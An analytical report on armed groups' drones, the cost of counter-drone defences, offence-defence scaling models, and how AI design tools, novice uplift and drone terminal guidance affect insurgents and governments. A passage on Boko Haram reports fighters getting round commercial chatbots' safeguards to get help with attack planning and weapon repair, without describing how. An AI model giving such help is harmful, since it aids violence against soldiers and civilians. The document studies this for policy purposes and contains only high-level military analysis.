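| Yemen | The Houthis | Deterrence, disrupted shipping, publicity | Iranian supply, control of a coast | Yes, while Iranian parts kept arriving |

Armed groups with drones captured towns in Myanmar, Mali and Syria, and in all three an organised infantry force attacked an army that was short of men, allies or morale. Groups that had drones but no such force, as in Mexico, did damage and spread fear but did not defeat the army. The cases studied also lean towards success, because analysts pick those in which drones drew attention. The Islamic State was the first armed group to use commercial drones on a large scale, in 2016 and 2017, but it lost Mosul and, by 2019, all its territory in Iraq and Syria. Hamas used drones to disable watchtowers and cameras on the Gaza border in October 2023,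 but the surprise did not stop Israel from invading.

*Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026) concludes that easier access to drones has given armed groups in Africa an advantage. allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* argues that drones there rarely bring victory, and cites Sudan, where both main parties have used them to gain ground while killing large numbers of civilians. Both can be true, since a group can become much better at hurting an army without becoming able to replace it. How much this limit matters depends on the group's goal. Insurgents who want to rule a country eventually have to take and hold its towns, while a trafficking group may only need to make one road too dangerous for a police patrol.

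## Can governments adapt, and what does defence cost them?

Armed groups keep their gains from drones only while governments lack an affordable defence. Russia and Ukraine have worked hardest to find one, so most published prices come from their war. The main long-range drone there is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself. It weighs about 200 kilograms and flies a programmed course to a fixed target, where it explodes. Most insurgents fly much smaller and cheaper drones, so prices from Ukraine need adjusting before they apply to Mali or Myanmar.

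### Why no single defence is enough

A defender first has to detect the drone. Air-defence radars are designed to detect fast, high-flying aircraft and struggle with a small drone that flies low and slowly, so Ukraine also uses acoustic sensors to listen for engines. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, credits Ukraine's high interception rate partly to a shared digital map that runs on a tablet and links these sensors to mobile gun teams and jamming crews. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster drones can cut reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds.

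Jamming costs the least per drone. In *Iran's Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone*, a brief for an American group that campaigns for missile defence, Reed (2026) reports that jamming and false satellite signals already stop most of the drones in large barrages at almost no cost per drone. But manufacturers keep bringing out drones that depend less on radio. A jammed drone also comes down somewhere with its explosives on board, as the monks in Muse found.

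A burst from a gun such as the German Gepard costs about $5,000, but the gun's range is short, so each one protects a single site. Interceptor drones, which chase and destroy attacking drones, cover more ground, and Ukraine was making about 1,000 a day in 2026. But they must be fast enough to catch their targets, and Russia's newest jet-powered drones reach 650 kilometres an hour. In NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026), a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee says that engineers can design an interceptor that fast but will struggle to make it cheaply in large numbers.

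Nets, concrete shelters and dispersed equipment limit the damage at a fixed site even without warning of an attack. *Rogues with Robots* (Moreland, 2025) describes nets as a simple and inexpensive way to protect key facilities. However, these measures don't protect a patrol on the road or stop the attacker from trying again.

Each method stops some of the drones that the others miss. As an invented example, suppose 100 Shaheds attack a city, and jamming stops 60 percent of the drones it meets, interceptors 70 percent and guns 30 percent. Jamming leaves 40 drones, the interceptors leave 12 of those, and the guns leave about eight. With interceptors alone, the defender would have launched 100 of them instead of 40, and 30 drones would have got through. Real layers are less independent than this, because a drone that resists jamming may also be faster than the rest, and so harder to hit.

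### The price of stopping one drone

If an interceptor costs *c* and destroys its target with probability *p*, a defender who keeps firing until the drone is down needs 1/*p* shots on average, at a total cost of *c*/*p*. Dividing by the drone's cost, *a*, gives a cost-exchange ratio of *c*/(*p·a*). If *p* is 0.5, the defender needs two shots on average, and the ratio is twice the ratio of the unit prices, *c*/*a*.

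The two attacking drones in the table are a Shahed at $35,000, CSIS's estimate and the middle of Reed's range, and a small drone at $500. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, puts the Ukrainian Sting interceptor at about $2,500. A spokesman for its maker told Fox News that one can cost as little as $1,400 to produce, and the same report gives the Sting's success rate as 90 percent. The other prices come from Reed, as does the 95 percent success rate for the American Surveyor, the highest reported. The remaining probabilities are assumptions.

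| Defence | Cost per shot (*c*) | Kill probability (*p*) | Cost per drone stopped (*c*/*p*) | Ratio against a $35,000 drone | Ratio against a $500 drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 | 0.9 | $2,800 | 0.08 | 5.6 |
| Gepard gun burst | $5,000 | 0.5 (assumed) | $10,000 | 0.29 | 20 |
| Surveyor interceptor drone | $15,000 | 0.95 | $15,800 | 0.45 | 32 |
| Air-to-air missile | $1 million | 0.9 (assumed) | $1.1 million | 32 | 2,200 |
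| Patriot missile | $4 million | 0.9 (assumed) | $4.4 million | 127 | 8,900 |

Cheap interceptors have turned the cost ratio for slow Shaheds in Ukraine's favour. None of the five weapons does the same against a $500 drone, which is closer to what most insurgents fly. A farm drone like those Myanmar's resistance bought for about $6,250 lies in between. If a Sting worked as well against a farm drone as against a Shahed, the ratio would be 0.44, and the group would lose a drone it meant to reuse. Against the smallest drones, jamming and nets are the affordable defences.

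These ratios are rough. Russia reportedly paid about $70,000 per Shahed in 2025, down from $200,000 in 2022. Using the 2025 price would halve every ratio in the fifth column. The table also leaves out radars, jammers and crews, which a defender pays for whether or not anyone attacks.

Ukraine's advantage may not last either. Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, reports that Ukraine was stopping 55 percent of jet-powered drones in September 2026, and that President Zelensky said Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*, puts the cost of stopping one jet drone at between $2,000 and $4 million. But speed costs the attacker money too. Vedmedenko (2026), in *Shahed*, an article for the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, argues that better defences are forcing Russia to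 build increasingly expensive versions of a weapon whose main attraction was its low price.

### When a bad ratio is still worth paying

The cost-exchange ratio leaves out the damage the drone would have done. Let *q* be the probability that a drone hits if nobody stops it, and *D* the damage it would then do. Holding fire costs the defender *q·D* on average. Firing one interceptor, which stops the drone with probability *p*, costs *c* and leaves an expected loss of (1 − *p*)·*q·D*. Firing therefore lowers the defender's expected cost when *c* is less than *p·q·D*, a condition that does not depend on the price of the attacking drone.

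If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.5, a $4 million Patriot is worth firing at any drone that would do more than $8.9 million of damage if it hit, whether the drone cost $35,000 or $500. For a $2,500 Sting, the threshold is about $5,600, less than the price of most army trucks. The value of *q* is a guess. CSIS found that fewer than one Shahed in ten hit its target between 2022 and 2024, but that rate already reflects Ukraine's defences, so *q* must be higher than that.

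Peter Mitchell, a US Army air-defence officer, makes the same argument for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Mitchell thinks an interceptor's cost should be compared with the loss it prevents, so a $4 million missile is cheap if it saves a $2.5 billion destroyer and its crew. Mitchell accepts that firing such missiles at $500 drones is unsustainable, but worries that armies will also try to save money on defence against ballistic missiles, for which no cheap option exists.

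A defender with few missiles must also think about the next attack. According to Just Security, Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced Patriot interceptors in a year, or 50 a month, while Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months, or 175 a month. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* reports that Ukraine intercepted 10.2 percent of ballistic missiles in 2026, though it often stops more than 85 percent of Shahed-type drones. If a crew could save $36 million on average by keeping its last Patriot for a ballistic missile, it should fire at a drone only when *p·q·D* exceeds $36 million, nine times the missile's price.

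The United States faced this problem in its 2026 war with Iran, when its forces sometimes fired missiles worth more than $1 million at Shahed drones (Fortune, 2026). Livingstone (2026), in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*, reports that the United States and its allies used up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days and then asked Ukraine for help. The US military, the richest in the world, had adapted more slowly than Ukraine's, which was much poorer but faced these drones every night.

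Good defence also raises the attacker's costs. CSIS calculated that Russia spent about $350,000 on Shaheds for each target it struck, because only about one in ten arrived. Russia's most cost-effective missile cost around $1 million per target. If Ukraine stopped 95 percent of the drones instead of 90, the Shahed figure would double to $700,000. Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, reports that the interception rate rose from 80.2 percent in December to 90 percent in March, which roughly halved the share that got through. These rates cover the whole defence, which has several layers and often fires several shots, so they cannot be used as values of *p*.

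### What happens when both sides spend more?

The calculations so far assume a fixed attack size, but in a long war both sides usually buy more weapons. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines which side benefits when both invest more. It models the attacker's success as a function *F*(*A*, *D*) of the attacker's investment, *A*, and the defender's, *D* (here spending, not damage), and increases both while keeping their ratio fixed. Under some older definitions of the offence-defence balance, only the ratio mattered, so $6 million against $2 million would end the same way as $3 million against $1 million.

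Their model of a ground invasion shows why it might not. A front has ten points where an attack could come. The defender does not know which the attacker will choose, so it spreads its force evenly. The attacker masses at a few points, each with room for one unit of force. Breaking through takes twice as many troops as the defender has at that point, and any attackers beyond that number get past.

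With one unit on each side, the defender has 0.1 units at every point. The attacker uses up 0.2 units breaking through, and 0.8 get past. With two units each, 1.2 get past. With four each, 0.8 get past. With five each, none do, because the defender now has 0.5 units at every point, enough to stop the largest force that fits there. Equal growth on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

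Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and found it again in a model of the hunt for software flaws. They give four conditions that together produce it:

- A fully defended point is safe.
- With enough money, the defender can fully defend every point.
- At lower levels of spending, the attacker can find a weak point.
- Success at one point is worth something, and failure at every point means that the whole attack fails.

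Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition. Interceptors get in one another's way, so a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them. In a simple model, *A* missiles face *D* interceptors, each interceptor has probability *P* of destroying its target, and each missile that survives has probability *Q* of hitting. The expected number of hits is *Q·A*·(1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*). With one interceptor per missile, *P* at 0.9 and *Q* at 1, ten missiles produce one hit on average and 100 produce ten, so proportional growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

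Drones may behave differently, because defensive drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it "plausible but far from certain" that defence would gain the advantage once swarms became large enough. They wrote when armed swarms were still speculative, and they considered only drones fighting drones. Jammers and guns cover an area, which probably makes it easier to defend a target fully.

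Most civil wars seem to lie on the early part of the curve. In the invasion model, a defender with half a unit at each point can stop an attacker of any size, so the force it needs depends only on the number of points. Defending ten points takes five units, and defending 1,000 takes 500. A government with thousands of posts and checkpoints therefore needs a large force even if it faces only a few hundred fighters. In the Sahel, where government forces rarely use counter-drone equipment, more drones on both sides would probably help insurgents for now.

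A government can adapt by buying more defences or guarding fewer places. Myanmar's army did both when it gave up much of the countryside and put jammers at nearly all its major bases. The invasion model leaves out reinforcements, which favour a government with helicopters and decent roads. It also treats all places as equally valuable, while a real army can leave minor posts weakly defended to protect its airfields.

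### The case that drones changed little

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) doubted that drones favour attackers or weaker armies. They tested the common claims that drones slip past air defences, close the gap between strong and weak forces, and make close combat unnecessary. Since the 1960s, they argue, radar and guided missiles have made the air deadly for anything an enemy can detect, so aircraft and air defences each try to find the other while staying hidden. Doing this well takes early-warning radar, electronic warfare, decoys and trained crews, and a drone without such support is an easy target.

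Calcara and colleagues looked at wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, the region over which Azerbaijan fought Armenia in 2020. They point out that Azerbaijan, whose victory many commentators credited to its drones, was already the stronger side, and that Turkey supplied it with drones, electronic warfare units, aircraft and skilled personnel. Armenian troops made themselves easy to hit by moving in large groups, in the open and by day. In the decisive battle, for the town of Shusha, fog kept Azerbaijan's drones from attacking armoured vehicles. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers marched for five days through forests and ravines, then fought some 2,000 defenders in the streets. Armenia, the weaker side, flew few drones of its own and turned to ballistic missiles as a last resort.

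Later experience with large drones has mostly supported them. A Ukrainian air force pilot quoted by Lawfare put the chance that Russia would shoot down a Gray Eagle, a large American drone, at 90 percent. But their study covers only drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms, and the argument fits smaller ones less well. Hiding matters most when losing an aircraft is expensive. Russia has often accepted losses of more than 75 percent of its Shaheds to wear down Ukraine's defences, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*. A force that can accept such losses does not need to keep most of its drones hidden.

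Moreland argues that drones have revolutionised conflict and cites the 2019 attack on the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq. Eighteen drones and seven cruise missiles got past defences that included Patriot missiles, and the damage temporarily shut down about 5 percent of the world's oil supply. The Houthis claimed the attack, but most Western analysts assumed that Iran was involved, so the attack is weak evidence of what insurgents can do alone.

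The evidence on weaker armies is also mixed. Calcara and colleagues concluded that drones alone could not make up for Ukraine's conventional inferiority. Ukraine has since held out for more than four years and relied heavily on drones, but it has also had Western weapons and money. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) found that drones had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because each quickly copied the other. Copying happens in civil wars too. Myanmar's army, for example, set up its drone directorate less than a year after Operation 1027.

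### States that fly cheap drones

States can copy cheap weapons on a scale that armed groups cannot. Ukraine's 1,000 interceptors a day, at $2,500 each, would cost about $900 million a year, the price of some 230 Patriot missiles. Russia's main Shahed plant made 7 to 10 drones per working day when it opened and about 170 by spring 2025. The United States has copied the Shahed, and its version costs about $35,000, compared with $1.3 million for a Tomahawk cruise missile.

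In Sudan, the army and the Rapid Support Forces both fly drones. According to ACLED figures in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026), drones killed at least 2,670 people there in 2025, including fighters and civilians. Deaths rose by 600 percent from the year before while attacks rose by 81 percent, so the average attack killed almost four times as many people. An ACLED analyst said drones had enabled ground offensives and weakened enemy defences. Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt supply the army's drone technology, and networks linked to the United Arab Emirates supply the Rapid Support Forces. Home workshops have little effect on the outcome when both sides have such sponsors.

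Haiti's government had almost no air force when it turned to small drones. In March 2025 a new task force began attacking gangs in the capital, Port-au-Prince, with explosive drones, with help from a private security company run by Erik Prince, the founder of Blackwater. The United Nations estimated at the time that gangs controlled at least 85 percent of the city. The drones could reach districts that the police could not safely enter, and they killed hundreds of people in 2025, most of them alleged gang members. In September 2025 a strike aimed at a gang leader in Cité Soleil, a very poor district, killed at least eight children, according to residents and human rights campaigners. The gangs still held most of the capital at the end of the year, because the police had too few officers to occupy the streets after a strike.

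The Myanmar army's drones have killed many civilians too. Governments that respond to insurgents' drones with more strikes of their own may therefore harm many of the people they claim to protect.

### Can a poor government manage without a patron?

Few wars show clearly whether a government can adapt without outside help. Myanmar's army had Chinese and Russian backing, Mali has Russian troops, and Haiti hired foreign contractors. Nigeria depends less on any one sponsor. Its air force began training in 2025 on a radar system that detects, follows and disables drones, according to ADF, and its forces also carry Lithuanian hand-held jammers. The military is working on its own drones with Terra Industries, a company in Abuja. Few other armies have got this far. ADF cites analysts who found that forces in conflicts worldwide have invested in attack drones, but that very few can intercept small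 armed ones.

Governments can now afford interceptors, since 1,000 Stings would cost $2.5 million, less than a single Patriot missile. Covering a whole country is harder. A government that gave each of 500 posts $100,000 worth of sensors, jammers and guns that last five years would spend $10 million a year before wages. If insurgents attacked six times a month, roughly the rate of the main groups in Mali, the defence would cost about $139,000 per attack, almost 280 times the price of a $500 drone. That may still be worth paying if a typical attack would otherwise kill soldiers or destroy an armoured vehicle. Equipping only the 50 most important posts would cut the cost to $1 million a year, but insurgents could then attack the other 450.

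Poor governments also adapt more slowly. Reed expects new versions of the Shahed to keep appearing within months of each new defence. Ukraine can respond because it has engineers, manufacturers and pilots who talk to one another. An army that orders jammers from abroad through an annual budget will often receive equipment designed for last year's drones. It may also have to wait behind American buyers for Ukrainian interceptors.

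Some useful measures avoid this problem. Moreland notes that Ukraine has used machine guns effectively against slow drones, and an army can hang nets, move its fuel underground and stop parking vehicles together without buying anything advanced. The army's opponents are usually poor as well. JNIM's drone methods have changed little, so Mali's army can keep pace with them far more easily than it could with Russia's.

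## What does AI change for armed groups and for governments?

AI could help groups such as JNIM adapt faster by designing parts, teaching people to build and repair things, or steering drones that have lost their radio link. Researchers have tested AI design on benchmarks and AI teaching in a laboratory, while most evidence on automated guidance comes from the war in Ukraine.

### Drawing a part from a description

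Engineers had software that proposes shapes for parts long before chatbots existed. In generative design, an engineer has to specify where a part attaches, the load it must carry and its material. A program then tries many shapes and keeps the light ones that pass a simulated strength test. Text-to-CAD (computer-aided design) requires less of the user, who describes a part in ordinary words while a language model writes the commands that build it in a 3D design program. Most text-to-CAD systems don't include a strength test.

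*Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) tested 13 combinations of an AI model and the software that lets it work through a task on its own. Each combination attempted 100 design jobs in FreeCAD, a free design program. Chen, Xia and Mao work for gNucleus AI, a company in this field. The best system overall, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, scored 61 percent, but no system led on every kind of job.

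| Design job | Number of jobs | Best average score | Attempts by all 13 systems that scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a part from a written description | 30 | 55% | 23% |
| Build a part, then change it as instructed | 30 | 44% | 42% |
| Rebuild a part from an engineering drawing | 40 | 85% | 28% |

These figures are averages of partial credit, not the share of jobs that a system completed. Each attempt gets one score for the shape, *g*, and another for the listed dimensions, *s*, both between 0 and 1. The final score is 2*gs*/(*g* + *s*), which stays low if either score is low. On one connector with 44 listed dimensions, two systems got every dimension right but scored only 0.265 for shape, so each one's final score was 2 × 0.265 × 1/1.265, or 0.42.

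The test gives no credit for volume to a part whose volume is off by 1 percent, although a camera bracket with that error would probably work. But a part that scores 1.0 might snap under its first load, because the test includes no stress analysis. The test also leaves out how parts fit together in an assembly, whether anyone could manufacture them reliably, and the later choices of plastic or metal, printer settings and finishing.

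Some researchers have begun to test whether AI designs work. Chen and colleagues describe CAD-bench, a separate benchmark with a similar name, whose 17 tasks include matching screw threads and sets of gears. It uses a physics simulation to check whether the finished parts move together as they should. The benchmark is small and tests the parts only in simulation.

AI models already do well on easier design problems. *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (De Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà, 2026) tested a range of models on 97 mechanical design problems and let them revise their work over several rounds. The top four scored almost the same, about 0.89 out of 1, and produced a usable 3D shape for 96 of the 97 problems. Compact models did about as well as much larger ones. This matters for armed groups because a compact open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter,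 may run offline on an ordinary computer.

Cost is not much of an obstacle either. The cheapest system per point in the gNucleus test, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, worked through all 100 jobs for $318, or about $3 each, and took 14 minutes per job on average. Users can try again if they recognise a bad design, but otherwise they will find out when the part breaks.

How much AI adds to weapon design depends on what a group can already download. Hobbyists have shared tested gun designs for years, so a new AI-drawn gun would offer a workshop little except the risk of using an untested design. AI is better suited to drone mounts and casings, since groups keep changing them and small errors rarely matter. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen describe the design stage as critical and say it requires specific know-how, especially for adapting and improving a design. Fighters in Myanmar got some of that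 know-how from enthusiasts abroad. An AI model that revises a bracket in 15 minutes could replace some of those enthusiasts, but not the ones who had built and fired the weapon.

AI scores highest at rebuilding a part from a drawing, and governments may gain more from this ability. If an army has drawings of old equipment but no design files, AI could turn the drawings into printable files much faster than a short-staffed engineering office could. Inspectors would still have to certify each part.

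### How much does AI help a beginner make things?

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a tool, such as an AI model, than with what was available before. It is harder to measure for physical work than for design, because making things depends on tacit skill, which is know-how that people cannot fully put into words. For example, a skilled machinist can hear that a drill bit is about to break.

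Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of AI help with hands-on fabrication, such as machining, printing or assembly. The nearest equivalent is a biology study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous answers, so they could not have affected the result.

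Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it, so they overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help them.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the easiest of the core tasks, growing cells, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with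 a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

If the same estimate held for a workshop where five of every 50 recruits would learn a job unaided, AI would raise that number to seven, with a plausible range of four to 13. The two extra trained people would help, but a commander would probably gain more from one experienced instructor.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching somebody's hands teaches more than reading a description. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

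For work on a computer, however, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology problems from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. The problems involved answering questions and writing code, with no lab work. If engineering follows the same pattern, AI should help an untrained person much more with drawing a part than with making it on a lathe.

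AI may help weapons-makers today more than it helped participants in the Boston laboratory trial. The models in that trial are more than a year old, and AI has improved quickly since. In the gNucleus test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 22 points higher on engineering drawings than Claude Opus 5 did with the same software around it. A beginner in a workshop also gets faster feedback than one growing cells, since a bad print is often visible within hours.

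Other differences suggest that armed groups would find the work harder than the participants did. The researchers supplied the building, equipment and materials, which armed groups have to find for themselves. Participants could also fail safely as often as they liked, whereas fighters in Myanmar were injured when a workshop exploded. *Hand by Hand* (2025), a paper on teaching physical skills, notes that most AI assistants offer speech, text or images but no physical feedback, so they cannot guide a learner's hand. But it also cites a study in which a manual based on ChatGPT helped trainees on a driving simulator switch on driver-assistance functions faster and more accurately. AI assistants should help most with this kind of learning, where the trainee follows a known procedure.

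### What is known about armed groups that use chatbots

Most armed groups that use AI use it for propaganda, and so do the governments they fight. According to Timbuktu Institute's *In Mali, generative AI joins the information war* (2026), jihadists, separatists, the military authorities and Russia's Africa Corps have all taken up generative AI for propaganda in Mali. According to Small Wars Journal (February 2026), armed groups' other uses of AI were still largely "aspirational".

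The same month, Rida Lyammouri, a senior fellow at the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, said in Al Jazeera's *Are drones, AI making it harder to fight armed groups* that groups there use offline AI tools to produce training material, images and press releases. Running a model offline makes sense in a region with poor internet, and it means no company can see what the groups ask or cut off their access. Lyammouri also said that such tools can help drones avoid detection and jamming, but the article describes no captured drone or particular attack that would confirm this.

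The most detailed study so far covers Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria, and its two factions, one of which belongs to the Islamic State. Cambridge University researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members, including mid-level commanders and technical specialists, ADF Magazine reported. According to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), the interviewees described using most well-known commercial chatbots for planning, logistics and fixing weapons, and said they had got round some of the safeguards. Leaders set up AI teams, allowed only trusted, trained people to use the tools, and brought in trainers from other countries.

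Juelich said the findings showed that others had "significantly underestimated" how far terrorist groups had adopted AI, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Her evidence supports that claim but is weaker on whether AI improved the group's results. Former members can report what the group asked and how pleased commanders were, but not what would have happened without AI. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that the accounts cover 2023 and 2024, with one running into 2025, so both the models and their safeguards have changed since.

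AI can give fighters advice without giving them the skill to use it. When trenches around army bases were stopping one group's attacks, its commanders asked AI how fighters could jump over them on motorcycles, copying a stunt from a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, which the group counted as a success, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

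The study also offers evidence on whether technology replaces organisation. Boko Haram chose operators, trained them and controlled their access, much as the Islamic State had done with its drone unit. A group without that discipline might get much less from the same chatbots.

Attackers who act alone have no such structure, and more of them now consult AI. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a marked rise in such cases that year. According to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, investigators and researchers have linked AI to attacks or foiled plots in countries including the United States, Canada, Israel and Finland. The uses included planning, surveillance and propaganda. Nair reported that in July 2025 the official who reviews Britain's terrorism laws knew of only one case there. In 2021, Jaswant Singh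 Chail told a chatbot about his plan to kill the Queen, then went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow. A court later sentenced him to nine years in prison.

A rise in the number of attackers who consult chatbots is a poor measure of how much AI helps them. People now ask chatbots questions that they used to type into search engines, so the number would rise even if AI gave attackers no advantage. The total number of attacks has not risen with it, at least in Europe. Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025, including failed and foiled ones, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives 58 for 2024. Most of the 2025 attacks involved lone attackers or small cells who used simple methods. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary",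 which fits this record better than predictions of a sudden jump.

### Steering after the radio link fails

A small attack drone is most likely to fail in the last stretch of its flight. Jammers are strongest near the target, and hills or buildings block the signal as the drone drops low, so the pilot's video breaks up. With automated guidance, the pilot flies the drone towards the target and selects it, and onboard software then recognises it in the camera image and steers the rest of the way without a radio link.

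CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Units that had needed eight or nine drones for each target needed one or two. The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who had a product to sell. The paper also says that accuracy was not very high and that a hit could mean landing within a reasonable distance of the intended point.

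The savings from AI guidance would be large even if the true improvement in hit rate were smaller. The average cost per hit is the price of a drone divided by its hit rate, so a $500 drone that hits 15 percent of the time costs about $3,300 per hit. At 75 percent, it costs about $670 per hit before counting the guidance. Guidance that raised the hit rate this much would lower the cost per hit as long as it added less than $2,000 to the price of each drone. If it only doubled the hit rate to 30 percent, it would have to add less than $500.

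Ukraine was slow to adopt AI guidance for its drones. It bought 10,000 AI-assisted drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million it built, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that it wanted to raise the share to half in 2025. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) found that June that Russia and Ukraine were racing to develop such drones but did not yet rely on them. That changed after about a year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes AI guidance spreading widely to short-range drones during 2025 and to longer-range ones in 2026, when the longer-range drones began to hit Russian supply convoys relentlessly. A defence source told Janes (2026), a publisher of military information, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 drones of one longer-range type in three months, most of them with AI guidance.

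Jamming has become less effective as a result. By the middle of 2026, Russia's electronic warfare had not kept pace with Ukraine's drones, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The Strategist reports that a Ukrainian specialist found that new versions of two Russian strike drones also carry onboard AI that recognises targets and steers the final approach.

People still do most of the flying. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that pilots fly the drones by hand and software takes over only for the last part. Its photo caption adds that full autonomy may be possible but is hardly desirable for the military. A Ukrainian pilot whose unit had tried AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with a vehicle driving over rough ground. The pilot expected more from drones that trail a thin glass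 fibre, which carries the video and controls and can't be jammed.

Some armed groups in the Sahel and around Lake Chad already fly fibre-optic drones, according to Niccola Milnes's 2026 study of drone incidents in the region. Governments there can therefore buy jammers that are useless against some drones, even if their opponents don't use AI.

Defenders can use the same guidance. The Lowdown (2026), reprinting a *New York Times* article, reported that Ukrainian interceptors made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones in the months after November 2025. The guidance helps interceptors a good deal because a Shahed is large and flies a steady course against an empty sky.

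### Skill, data and the price of defence

Automated guidance helps most when a side is short of trained pilots or drones. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use guided drones in between 30 minutes and a day. If that held in the Sahel, the 18 pilots in the Azawad front's attack on Gao airport would have needed about 144 hours of training in total, instead of the estimated 8,600. This is the most favourable case for the insurgents, because somebody still has to fly the drone to the target, and software doesn't do the planning needed to launch 25 at once. A higher hit rate would also help a group with few drones. With 100 drones, it would get 75 hits at CSIS's higher rate and 15 at the lower one.

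Milnes and Lyammouri write that the technical barrier "appears to have collapsed" because ordinary drones and offline AI now suffice for increasingly lethal attacks. Later evidence from the region suggests a smaller change. Government forces there have rarely used counter-drone equipment, so most attacks succeeded or failed for reasons unrelated to jamming, and many pilots still had only basic skills in 2025.

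Armies that rely on untrained recruits would benefit too, because a weapon that takes a day to learn suits a Myanmar army conscript at least as well as a guerrilla.

States are better able than armed groups to keep AI software working. Ukrainian companies build on open-source programs that anyone can use, and some collect training images from social media. But the software constantly needs new images, because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys. Ukraine's defence ministry holds a large store of battlefield footage and lets companies train on selected parts of it in a protected environment. Few armed groups could collect anything similar or employ the engineers to use it. According to CSIS, an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks but needs much longer to copy encrypted software.

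Research on wars between states tends to conclude that the side with the larger system has the advantage. The Australian Army Research Centre considers the speed at which an army can design, make, field and adapt drones a core determinant of its effectiveness. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that the advantage goes to the side that can process and act on information fastest and at the largest scale. These conclusions fit Russia and Ukraine, but they fit a civil war only when the government has an industry or a patron. Mali's army has little more battlefield data than JNIM does, but it has Russian partners whose home industry now builds guided drones (Bondar 2026, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*).

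Guidance software may also work better against the targets insurgents attack than against those governments attack. An army has trucks, armoured vehicles and parked aircraft with distinctive shapes. Guerrillas ride the same motorcycles as civilians and often wear the same clothes, so the two are hard to tell apart on camera. A government that let software choose among such targets would probably kill more civilians, and intelligence on who the fighters are would matter far more to it than better drones.

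AI may affect the balance most by raising the price of defence. Jamming is the cheapest way to stop a $500 drone, and it did much to rescue Myanmar's army. If AI guidance or fibre-optic control makes jamming unreliable, the defender needs nets, guns or interceptors. If guidance doubled the drone's price to $1,000, a Sting interceptor would cost 2.8 times as much as the drone instead of 5.6 times, but the defender would still pay more than when a jammer could stop the drone for almost nothing.

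How soon insurgents get dependable guidance probably depends on whether companies sell it as an ordinary consumer product, as they did with drones. Methods now spread quickly between groups in the Sahel, so if one group obtained working modules, others there could get them sooner.

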